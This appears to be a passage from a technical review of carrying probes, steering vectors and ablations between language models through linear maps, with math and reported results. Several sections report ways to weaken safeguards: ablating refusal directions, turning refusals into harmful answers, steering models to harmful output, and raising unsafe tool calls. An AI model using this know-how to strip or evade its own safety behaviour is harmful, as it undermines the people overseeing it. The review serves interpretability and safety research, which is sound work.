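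Researchers usually measure the map's quality on the same held-out texts with $R^2$, the share of the variation in B's hidden states that the map predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Sadeghi and Becker's maps reached 0.48–0.70 on neutral text. On texts about the properties they wanted to transfer, $R^2$ fell to 0.23–0.47 for sentiment and 0.13–0.26 for truthfulness. A low value is a warning, but the direction may still transfer well, because $R^2$ averages over thousands of dimensions and a direction occupies only one.

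Chen and colleagues also tested their maps by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in the other. They ran text through GPT-2 small up to layer 6, mapped the hidden states to GPT-2 medium, and finished the computation there. The average prediction error was 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). When they went from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger one, the error was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

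### What the fitting texts must cover

A map can be accurate on encyclopedia sentences and still distort a sentiment direction, because such sentences contain little praise or scorn. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, worked out how this happens. Suppose B's hidden states really are a linear function of A's, with matrix $M^*$. Let $C$ record how A's hidden states vary across the fitting texts (it is their covariance matrix times the number of texts). Ridge regression then sends a mean difference $\delta$ to

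$$M\delta = M^* S \delta, \qquad S = C(C + \beta I)^{-1}.$$

The ideal result would be $M^*\delta$, so all of the error comes from the matrix $S$. $S$ keeps only the fraction $e/(e+\beta)$ along a direction in which the texts used for fitting vary by an amount $e$.

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = (1, 1)$, and suppose that the fitting texts vary by 9 along the first coordinate but only by 0.1 along the second. Ridge regression keeps 90% of the first coordinate and 9% of the second, so $\delta$ effectively becomes $(0.90, 0.09)$. This turns the direction by 39 degrees before it reaches the other model.

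Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score, $\|S\delta\| / \|\delta\|$, which is 0.64 in the example. Computing it requires no labels from B, and when the score is low, adding suitable texts may help. For their sentiment probe, they added 256 unlabelled reviews to 5,400 ordinary questions, which improved the transfer.

The added texts must resemble the texts the direction will be used on, and a shared topic is not enough. One transferred direction scores whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The texts used to fit the map already included 600 questions from the same science exam, but without answers, and the map carried the direction poorly until those texts also included questions followed by answers.

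### Rotations and jointly trained maps

A ridge map has no natural way back. To go from B to A, researchers fit a second regression,

$$h_A \approx N h_B + c,$$

and $N$ is generally not the inverse of $M$. When the models differ in size, no exact inverse exists. Even with equal sizes, regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If each model had a single coordinate with variance 1, and the two correlated at 0.8, the best prediction in either direction would multiply by 0.8. A round trip would return only 64% of the original value.

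An orthogonal Procrustes map avoids this by allowing only rotations and reflections. If the larger model is the target, the map places the smaller space inside the larger one without changing any length or angle. Its matrix $Q$ comes from a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations and a set of scale factors. Researchers decompose the matrix of covariances between the two models' coordinates,

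$$\sum (h_B - \bar h_B)(h_A - \bar h_A)^\top = U D V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top,$$

and discard the scale factors $D$. The way back is simply the transpose, $Q^\top$.

Restricting the map to a rotation makes it only slightly less accurate. For each of thousands of words, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation and a ridge map on 6,000 of these directions, then steered 56 pairs of language models towards 300 other words. They judged each carried direction by correlating its side effects on all the other words with those of model B's own direction. For example, steering towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely. At middle depth the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the ridge map. Adding a rescaling based on how much each model's hidden states vary raised the rotation's correlation to 0.84,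 so most of the gap comes from the rotation's inability to stretch axes.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the two kinds of map transferred probes about equally well in 10 of 12 combinations of model pair and property. The rotation did clearly worse in the other two, both of which involved transferring sentiment probes into Gemma.

Chen and colleagues chose a middle course. They trained a forward map $f$ and a reverse map $g$ together to minimise the sum of four mean squared errors,

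$$\|f(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|g(h_B) - h_A\|^2 + \|g(f(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \|f(g(h_B)) - h_B\|^2.$$

The last two terms penalise any loss from mapping to the other model and back. Both maps are affine and can stretch axes, but they nearly undo each other. After mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and back, the small model predicted text as well as before. Mapping from medium to small and back raised the error only from 2.77 to 2.81, although the smaller space cannot hold everything in the larger one. For the Gemma pair, mapping from the larger model to the smaller and back raised the error from 2.36 to 2.66.

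A direction can also be transferred without a direct map between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains one dictionary of features for two models at once, then uses it to translate a steering vector for flattery from Llama to Qwen.

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Why should an affine map between two models exist at all? Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer pick up the same features of text, such as syntax and word meaning. Each model then stores these features in its own coordinates. Let $z$ be a shared description of a text, with more dimensions than either model has. The two hidden states are then

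$$h_A = P_A z + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B z + b_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are matrices that compress the description into each model's space. Going from A to B means undoing the first compression and applying the second, which gives

$$M = P_B P_A^{+}, \qquad b = b_B - M b_A,$$

with $P_A^{+}$ the pseudoinverse of $P_A$, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix of this shape has.

This is exact only if A's compression kept everything that B uses. For example, if the shared description includes sentiment, formality and sarcasm, but A keeps only the first two, an affine map can recover sarcasm only to the extent that sentiment and formality predict it. The derivation also assumes that the same features are active, with the same strength, at the two chosen layers, which is why Bello and colleagues pair layers at similar relative depths.

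Their direct evidence for the shared space is weak. They took the dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders, one for each Gemma 2 model, and fitted a linear map from one list of 16,384 vectors to the other. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, far less than for random matrices. But if the dictionary vectors have length one, as they usually do, the whole list being predicted has a norm of only 128, and a linear fit to unrelated vectors of that length would leave an error of about 113. The order of the entries in each dictionary is also arbitrary, so the fit may have matched unrelated features. Transferred directions that work in the target model are much better evidence.

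The conditions about data and tokenizer may be stricter than necessary. Bello et al. stay within one model family and describe differing tokenizers as a major obstacle to transfer between families. But Armstrong et al. and Sadeghi and Becker have since carried directions between families, using maps fitted only on last tokens.

### Two transfer laws

Steering vectors and probes need different treatment when carried between models, and temperature scales show why. Converting a reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A steering vector is like a rise in temperature, which is multiplied by 1.8 without adding 32, so a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. A probe is like a price per degree, which is divided by 1.8, so 90 cents per degree Celsius becomes 50 cents per degree Fahrenheit.

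If steering moves A's hidden state from $h_A$ to $h_A + s$, the mapped state moves by

$$M(h_A + s) + b - (M h_A + b) = M s.$$

The steering vector therefore goes forward through $M$, and the offset $b$ cancels. Bello and colleagues still add the offset when they transfer a steering vector. The derivation doesn't justify this, since the offset is the same vector whatever the property.

The length of the transferred vector $Ms$ is a poor guide to how strongly to apply it, because hidden states differ in scale between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, a typical hidden state has a length of about 10 in Llama and 40,000 in Gemma. They and others therefore scale $Ms$ to length one and set the strength to suit the target model.

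A probe $u$ gives each hidden state of A the score $u \cdot h_A$. To apply it in B, substitute the reverse map:

$$u \cdot h_A \approx u \cdot (N h_B + c) = (N^\top u) \cdot h_B + u \cdot c.$$

The probe $u$ becomes $N^\top u$, where $N^\top$ is the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $u \cdot c$ shifts every score equally, so it affects only the threshold. If the map is a rotation $Q$, then $N^\top = (Q^\top)^\top = Q = M$, and the two laws are the same.

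Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the distinction matters by using each law on the wrong kind of direction. Mean differences transferred with the probe law steered less than those transferred with the steering law in all 12 combinations of model pair and property. Probes transferred with the steering law still worked fairly well in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, they kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86–91% for probes transferred with the probe law.

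### Carrying an ablation

Ablation measures a component of the hidden state and then subtracts it, so it needs a vector to read with and a vector to subtract. In ordinary directional ablation, the two are the same. *LEACE* with two classes reads along the discriminant and subtracts along the mean difference. Both edits have the form

$$h' = h - \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot s}\, s = \left(I - \frac{s u^\top}{u \cdot s}\right) h,$$

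where $u$ is the reading vector and $s$ the subtracted one, leaving out any reset to the average. To carry the edit to B, send each vector by its own law:

$$s_B = M s, \qquad u_B = N^\top u, \qquad h_B' = \left(I - \frac{s_B u_B^\top}{u_B \cdot s_B}\right) h_B.$$

The dot product of $u_B$ with the edited state is $u_B \cdot h_B - u_B \cdot h_B = 0$, so the edit removes everything the transferred probe measures. If $N$ exactly undoes $M$, then $u_B \cdot s_B = u \cdot s$, and the denominator stays the same. With ridge maps, it has to be recomputed in B. If a round trip returns only 64% of the component, as in the one-coordinate example, dividing by the old value would leave 36% of the component in place. If $u_B \cdot s_B$ is close to zero, the edit subtracts a very large multiple of $s_B$, and the transfer is unusable.

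A small example shows the whole procedure. Let A have two dimensions and B three, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = M^{+} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this example, model B copies model A's two coordinates and adds their sum as a third. In A, $s = (1, 0)$ points along the mean difference in the earlier LEACE example, and $u = (1, -0.8)$ points along the discriminant. The steering law maps $s$ to $s_B = (1, 0, 1)$, and the probe law maps $u$ to $u_B = (0.93, -0.87, 0.07)$. The dot product of the two vectors is 1 in both models.

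In A, the edit changed the hidden state $(3, 1)$ to $(0.8, 1)$. The corresponding state in B is $(3, 1, 4)$, and its score along $u_B$ is 2.2, the same as in A. Subtracting $2.2 \times (1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.8, 1, 1.8)$, which is also the result of applying $M$ to $(0.8, 1)$. So editing the state in A and then mapping it to B gives the same result as mapping it first and editing it in B.

Even an ordinary ablation, with $u = s = (1, 0)$, needs two different vectors in B. It turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, so B should end at $(0, 1, 1)$. The two-vector edit, which here reads along $(0.67, -0.33, 0.33)$, gives that result. Projecting out $(1, 0, 1)$ alone overshoots, giving $(-0.5, 1, 0.5)$. Both edits would remove the mapped mean difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews, but they differ in what else they change. They would be identical if the map from A to B were a rotation.

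The two-vector formula is an inference from the transfer laws, and its advantage in real models is untested. Armstrong and colleagues ablated with transferred directions, but they mapped a single vector forward and projected it out. In a further experiment, they fitted a map at every layer, giving each layer its own transferred direction. Chen and colleagues transferred directions for a language such as German and set the component along the direction to a fixed value. This also involves both reading and writing, and they too used one forward-mapped vector for both.

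The closest precedent for the two-vector form is Chen and colleagues' transfer of whole sparse autoencoders. For each feature, a sparse autoencoder has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back. Chen and colleagues sent the detecting vectors through the reverse map and the writing vectors through the forward map, as the two laws require.

### From a small model to a large one

Every vector that $M$ produces is a linear combination of its columns, and $M$ has one column for each dimension of A. Directions carried from the smaller Gemma 2 model therefore span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. In the example, every carried vector has a third coordinate equal to the sum of the first two, so no direction in A becomes $(1, 1, -1)$.

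This limit need not harm a single direction, which takes up only one dimension. It matters when the larger model represents distinctions that the smaller one does not. Suppose favourable and unfavourable reviews differ in B by $(2.5, 0.5, 1.5)$, which is the mapped difference $(2, 0, 2)$ plus half of $(1, 1, -1)$. The extra part might reflect irony that only the larger model represents. The transferred probe gives this part a score of zero, so the edit subtracts $(2, 0, 2)$ and leaves $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, which a probe trained in B could still use to distinguish the reviews.

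Transferring a whole autoencoder makes it considerably less accurate. Chen and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small left 11% of the variation in that model's hidden states unexplained. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it left 39% of the variation in the larger model's hidden states unexplained. They think the rank limit partly explains the increase.

Mapping from the larger model to the smaller one loses information. The reverse map $N$ sends $(1, 1, -1)$ to zero, so a steering vector for the larger model's extra distinction would vanish in the smaller one. A fitted map would usually return a short vector consisting mostly of estimation error rather than exactly zero, and scaling this vector to length one would make it look like any other direction. Comparing its length with that of other mapped directions before rescaling can reveal the problem and takes little computation.

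## How well do transferred directions work?

A transferred probe usually keeps most of its accuracy in the new model. A transferred steering vector usually has the intended effect, but often a weaker one than the new model's own vector. Nearly all of this evidence comes from adding or subtracting a vector, and few studies have tested whether *removing* a transferred direction suppresses the property.

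### Between models of one family

Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors between the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In one test they steered with a refusal vector at a range of positive and negative strengths, and GPT-4.1 rated the responses. The transferred vector had about the same effect as the target model's own vector, whether it came from the smaller or the larger model. But each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

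They also used multiple-choice questions in which one answer displays a trait. They measured how strongly the 9B model preferred that answer, once with its own vector and once with the transferred one. On most tasks the two sets of scores correlated highly and differed little. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model answered the same questions both times, so even two vectors that had no effect would produce identical scores. Comparing how far each vector shifted the scores would be more informative.

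*VERS* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. With steering strength tuned separately for each model, a direction from the 1.7B Qwen3 model made larger Qwen3 models write fewer tokens and express fewer doubts at every size tested, up to 235B. Reading the larger models through a map worked less well. The small model had one trained component that explains a hidden state and another that rebuilds the state from the explanation. When the researchers applied both through the map to the 8B and 30B models, the rebuilt states captured 33–39% of the variation, compared with 63% in the small model.

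Chen and colleagues transferred probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, using eight classification datasets. A probe trained on the small model's hidden states was about as accurate in the larger model as a probe trained on that model. They also transferred probes that use only 1 to 50 features of a sparse autoencoder. Without retraining, these worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same features restored nearly all their accuracy, so the transferred features still contained the information.

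The map for this pair was quite inaccurate. When the small model started a computation and the larger one finished it, the prediction error was 3.99, higher than for either model alone (3.60 and 3.14). Evidently, a map can be accurate enough to transfer a probe even when it is too inaccurate to pass a computation from one model to the other.

### Steering towards 20 languages

The most detailed results within a family come from Chen and colleagues' experiment on the language of a response. For each of 20 European languages, they computed the mean difference between text in that language and English text. They then set the component along this direction to its average value for the language and gave the model 163 prompts that didn't specify a response language. The table shows the percentage of responses in the target language for eight languages and the average for all 20.

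| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

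Transferred vectors worked about as well as the model's own for German and Spanish but failed almost completely for Czech. Chen and colleagues found that transfer tended to work better for languages more common in web text. They had fitted the map on mostly English web text, so poor coverage of the less common languages is a likely reason for the weaker results.

In the 9B model, the transferred vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese produced responses in the target language 53–69% of the time, compared with 7–9% for the model's own vectors. It is unclear why the model's own vectors for these four languages failed, since the same procedure produced a good one for German. A transferred vector can therefore look excellent just because it is compared with a bad one.

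Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well, and never outperformed the target model's own vectors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template is the cause. They took these vectors from the last token of the prompt, after special tokens that mark the speakers' turns, and such tokens don't occur in the web text used to fit the map. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples.

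### Structure transfers more evenly than meaning

The language results suggest that success with one property is a poor predictor of success with another. Chen and colleagues examined this for the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. They had another model rewrite each sentence several times, keeping the grammatical structure but changing the content. They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. For example, a feature that responds to the last comma in a list is structural, while one that responds to food is semantic.

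Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributes to the prediction of each next token, and correlated these contributions before and after transfer to GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly to represent increasingly specific meanings, while the core mechanisms for grammar stay similar.

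The classification is noisy because it depends on how well the other model rewrote the sentences. A correlation also doesn't show what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. Still, most properties people want to suppress, including sentiment, concern meaning, where the results vary most.

### Between families: one map for many concepts?

Models from different families have different tokenizers and training data, so transfer between them is a harder test. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven concepts, including happiness, fear and sycophancy, in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the map by ordinary least squares and added the transferred vector to the target's hidden states.

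Ten of the 108 transfers in their results table moved the target model away from the concept, most of them only slightly. They report that only 4 of 216 cases failed to move the model towards the concept, but that total includes every entry in the table, even the untouched models and the models steered with their own vectors.

A bigger problem is that they fitted each map on the very texts that define the concept. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector was a mean difference. If the map is exact on those texts, so that $M h_A = h_B$ for each of them, it follows that

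$$M\Delta\mu_A = \Delta\mu_B,$$

and the "transferred" vector is simply the target's own mean difference. Least squares can usually achieve such an exact fit when there are fewer texts than dimensions. This may be why many of the scores were almost the same for both vectors, such as 62.20% and 62.17% for one concept in Qwen2.

Their second experiment is a better test, because they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. They conclude that one map works for many concepts, and report 17 failures. I count 22 failures among the 108 transfers in the table, so their conclusion mostly holds for the direction of the effect. But the effect often shrank, as the results for happiness show. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 10, and each transfer column gives a score for each of the two source models.

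| Target model | Untouched | Own vector | Map fitted on happiness texts | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16, 8.92 | 6.34, 5.72 |
| Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32, 7.66 | 3.88, 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34, 7.72 | 6.68, 7.72 |

With the unrelated map, two of the six transfers worked as well or nearly as well as before, and the other four lost most of their effect. Some map is still clearly necessary. On the seven mean-difference concepts, using a random matrix or no map failed to beat the untouched model in 23 of 35 cases and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing in the other 12.

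Huang and colleagues also transferred a vector for harmful content from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. Steering the small model with its own vector made at most 54% of its outputs harmful, while steering the larger model with the transferred vector made 86–88% of its outputs harmful. So a small model that responds weakly to steering can still supply a strong vector for a larger one. But the map again came from texts about the concept, so much of the vector's quality may have come from the larger model's own hidden states.

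### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by fitting their maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences. They transferred probes and mean differences between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each by its own transfer law, and compared them with the target model's own directions. A value of 1 in the table means the transferred direction worked as well as the target's own. For probes, the value is the share of above-chance AUROC kept, and for steering it is the share of the effect kept when both directions have the same side effect on neutral text.

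| Transfer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

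After transfer, probes kept 81–91% of their performance and steering vectors kept 44–93%, with probes doing better in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance that keeping at least 80% would count as strong sharing between models and keeping less than 50% as weak. Nine of the 12 cases were therefore inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds, so they treat the advantage of probes as a tendency in these three models.

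Part of the probes' advantage over steering comes from measuring them by AUROC, which flattens out near 1, so a good probe can lose a lot of separation before its AUROC falls much. With normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.97 means that the class averages are 2.7 standard deviations apart. A probe that loses a third of that distance still has an AUROC of about 0.89, which keeps 84% of its original margin above 0.5. Measured by distance, the transferred probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The gap was clearer for the direction that marks questions a model can't answer, where probes kept 82–92% of the distance and steering vectors produced 30–79% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors.

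The loss in steering may also come more from errors in the maps than from differences between the models, since the maps predicted hidden states much less accurately on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text. Steering strength also depends on which source direction is transferred. For sentiment, a direction partway between the probe and the mean difference, transferred from Llama or Gemma, steered Qwen 10–20% more strongly than Qwen's own mean difference.

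*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal (2026) that gives weaker evidence for transfer. Across all 20 ordered pairs of five models, transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between the two kinds of vector was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Because the models' own vectors beat the baseline by only about two points, this test could hardly have shown whether transfer preserves a strong effect.

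### From words to images

In November 2026 Murphy and Brostow extended transfer to models that work with images. Between language models, their rotation for word directions had reproduced the pattern of side effects about 92% as well as a ridge map, in both middle and late layers, while rotations fitted on shuffled words reproduced none of it. The pattern of side effects can be similar even when the push differs in strength.

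The researchers then took the difference between language models' directions for two objects, such as "elephant" and "dog", and added it to the image representation of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they changed the representation of the whole image, Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when they used its own direction. When they changed only one half of a picture with two dogs, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests.

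Image classifiers that had never seen text were much harder to steer with transferred directions. A direction from a language model had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and transfer from classifiers to language models achieved 20%. Transferred directions moved the output the right way on average in all 437 pairs of models, but about two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The direction for one breed of dog, for example, would partly be a direction for dogs in general.

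### Tool-calling models

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied models that can call tools, which means they can ask a program to, for example, change a record or publish a text. Such a model may decline a harmful request in words and still propose the call that carries it out. The researchers estimated a direction for unsafe calls in a smaller model, mapped it to a larger one using only harmless inputs, and then added or subtracted it. The table shows the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points.

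| Target model | Transferred vector added | Own vector added | Transferred vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B (from 9B) | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested |
| Ministral 3 14B (from 8B) | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (from 8B) | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The transferred vector worked far better than the model's own vector in one case and far worse in another, partly because the researchers chose the strengths independently. Qwen had proposed no relevant calls in 340 development responses, so they had nothing to reduce and didn't subtract the vector there.

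In Llama 70B, a direction estimated after shuffling the labels raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the transferred direction did, which raises doubts about what the transferred direction represents. Random directions changed the rate in the larger models by at most 1.6 points. The shuffled-label direction is still computed from real hidden states, so it may lie along an axis on which those states vary a lot and the model is sensitive to any change.

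The measurement is also uncertain. Language models judged the Llama 70B responses, and no humans checked the labels. Two of the judges disagreed on 59% of 952 candidate calls, and the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

### What happens when a transferred direction is removed?

None of the studies described so far in this section ablated a transferred direction. Bello, Huang, Sadeghi, Murphy, Bonás and their colleagues all added or subtracted a vector. Chen and colleagues replaced the component along the direction with a fixed value. This erases the original component, but they chose the value to make the model produce a particular language, not to suppress one. Only Armstrong and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, projected mapped directions out of the target model.

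The clearest positive result on removal needs no map and comes from an audio language model, which is a text model with a speech component attached. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) estimates two refusal directions in Qwen2.5-Omni from 588 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, one with the prompts as speech and the other with the prompts as text given directly to the text model inside it. The paper then ablates each direction at layer 16 and measures how much the model's preference for starting its answer with a refusal falls.

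On spoken input, ablating the text direction had 99% of the effect of ablating the speech direction. On written prompts, ablating the speech direction had 73% of the effect of ablating the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. With paraphrased speech, the speech direction still had 75% of the effect it had with the original wording, so shared wording explains only part of the transfer. However, the model may internally transcribe speech and then process it as text. Because both experiments use the same text model, they show transfer between kinds of input more than between models.

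Their measure also covers only the first token. In a separate test on four audio models, ablation lowered the preference for refusing by similar amounts, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni to none in another model.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that ablating an independently built direction did not reduce misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction lowered this to 10%, but the rate was 27% after ablating the independently built one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the independently built direction worked best at the last layer, where an ablation acts directly on the output. Ablating it at every layer made the text incoherent.

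For geometric reasons, removal can be expected to transfer less well than addition. An added vector works if it overlaps enough with a direction the model responds to, but an ablated direction has to match closely, because ablation leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the shift when the cosine similarity is $c$. In 10 of Sadeghi and Becker's 12 cases, the transferred mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.53–0.81 with the target's own. Projecting it out would leave 34–72% of the difference between the class averages along the target's own mean difference.

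The other two cases, sentiment directions transferred to Gemma from Llama and Qwen, are more extreme. Their cosines with Gemma's own mean difference were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker think that most of Gemma's mean difference is unrelated to sentiment, and that the transferred directions overlap with the part that is related. Ablating either direction would leave at least 97% of the gap between positive and negative texts along Gemma's mean difference, so a new linear probe could still detect sentiment easily. Ablation might have a larger effect on what Gemma writes, but nobody has measured it.

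### When is transfer worth the trouble?

Estimating a single direction afresh in the target model is usually easier than transferring it. A mean difference needs only labelled texts and one run of the target model on each. Researchers can reuse the labelled texts from the source model if they still have them. Transfer also requires recording the target's hidden states on thousands of texts to fit the map, so it can't be used on a model whose hidden states are inaccessible. Researchers then still have to choose a layer and a steering strength in the target.

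Transfer has a clearer advantage when the labels come from the model's own behaviour and the target model rarely shows that behaviour. This may explain why Qwen3.5 27B's own vector had almost no effect on it, while the vector from the smaller model had a very large effect. Qwen3.5 27B had only four unsafe responses in the data Bonás and colleagues used to choose a layer. Transfer can't help if the behaviour is rare in the smaller model too.

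Transfer can also save work when the thing being transferred takes a lot of computation to train. Chen and colleagues used a transferred sparse autoencoder as the starting point for training one on a larger model, and needed 30–50% less computation to reach a high accuracy, including the computation used to fit the map between the models. One map can also transfer many directions. Murphy and Brostow's map worked for hundreds of words it hadn't been fitted on. A map could be the only practical option for a team that has hundreds of directions for one model but has lost, or isn't allowed to share, the texts used to find them.

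## What else changes when a direction is removed?

Because concept directions overlap, removing one can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the removed property. The usual tests miss many of these side effects.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose a model records sentiment along $v = (1, 0)$ and formality along $u = (0.3, 0.95)$, two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Ablating $v$ turns $u$ into $(0, 0.95)$. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) points out that ablating one direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the other's squared length, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. This is the same formula used earlier for an imprecisely estimated direction. Here the fraction is 0.91, so formality loses 9% of its squared length, or about 5% of its length. The formality reading from a probe along $u$ also falls by 9%.

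Removing a direction also removes part of any other direction that overlaps with it. The other direction loses 25% of its squared length if the cosine between the two is 0.5, and 81% if it is 0.9. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one removes only 0.02% of the other's squared length. Overlap alone therefore mostly damages related properties, but later layers can spread the damage.

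An edit can leave formality completely intact. It still subtracts multiples of $v$, but it uses a vector at right angles to $u$ to measure how much to subtract, so a formal text with no sentiment does not change. However, the edit lengthens some other hidden states. Samanta and colleagues prove that the largest stretch is by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This bound is 1.05 when the cosine $c$ is 0.3 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

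One experiment tested an extreme case, where features A and B point in opposite directions, in 30 tiny networks that represent 16 features in four dimensions. Removing B's direction lowered the AUROC for detecting B from 0.85 to 0.50 but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, the smallest edit that prevents linear probes from detecting a feature, raised that error almost as much, to 0.044.

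Training the network to keep B out of its output, without changing the hidden state, did not affect A's error, but it hid B instead of removing it. In 100 such networks, resetting a single number in the output layer raised the AUROC for B from 0.51 to 0.82.

### Correlated properties

LEACE can also damage a property that has its own direction, if that property is correlated with the removed one in the texts used to fit the edit. Suppose half the reviews in a set are favourable. Horror films account for 80% of the unfavourable reviews and 20% of the favourable ones, and the rest are of documentaries. One coordinate of the hidden state records sentiment, and another records genre, with 1 for horror and 0 for documentaries. The genre coordinate therefore averages 0.8 for unfavourable reviews and 0.2 for favourable ones.

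LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it lowers the genre value of every unfavourable review by 0.3 and raises that of every favourable one by 0.3. This shrinks the gap in genre value between the average horror review and the average documentary review from 1 to 0.64. The edit also adds a new trace of sentiment. A horror review now has a genre value of 0.7 if it is unfavourable and 1.3 if it is favourable, so anyone who knows the genre can tell the sentiment from this value.

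*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses the lost genre information with a method that keeps the linear link between the hidden states and a chosen task, while still preventing linear probes from detecting the unwanted property. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that the trace of sentiment within a genre must remain whenever the edited states keep linear information about a task that correlates with the property. It also notes that the benefit can disappear, because for a property with two values, a linear classifier retrained on the edited states without regularisation makes the same predictions after either edit.

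### Measuring side effects

The most common check is to run a capability test, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, before and after the edit. A stable score means the model gets about as many questions right as before, but not necessarily the same ones, because newly right answers can cancel out newly wrong ones. The test also doesn't measure whether the model has become more agreeable, cautious or optimistic.

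Another check compares the model's next-token probabilities on neutral text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the edited model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, reject any setting whose average divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1. For scale, a change from even odds between two words to 29% against 71% has a divergence of about 0.1.

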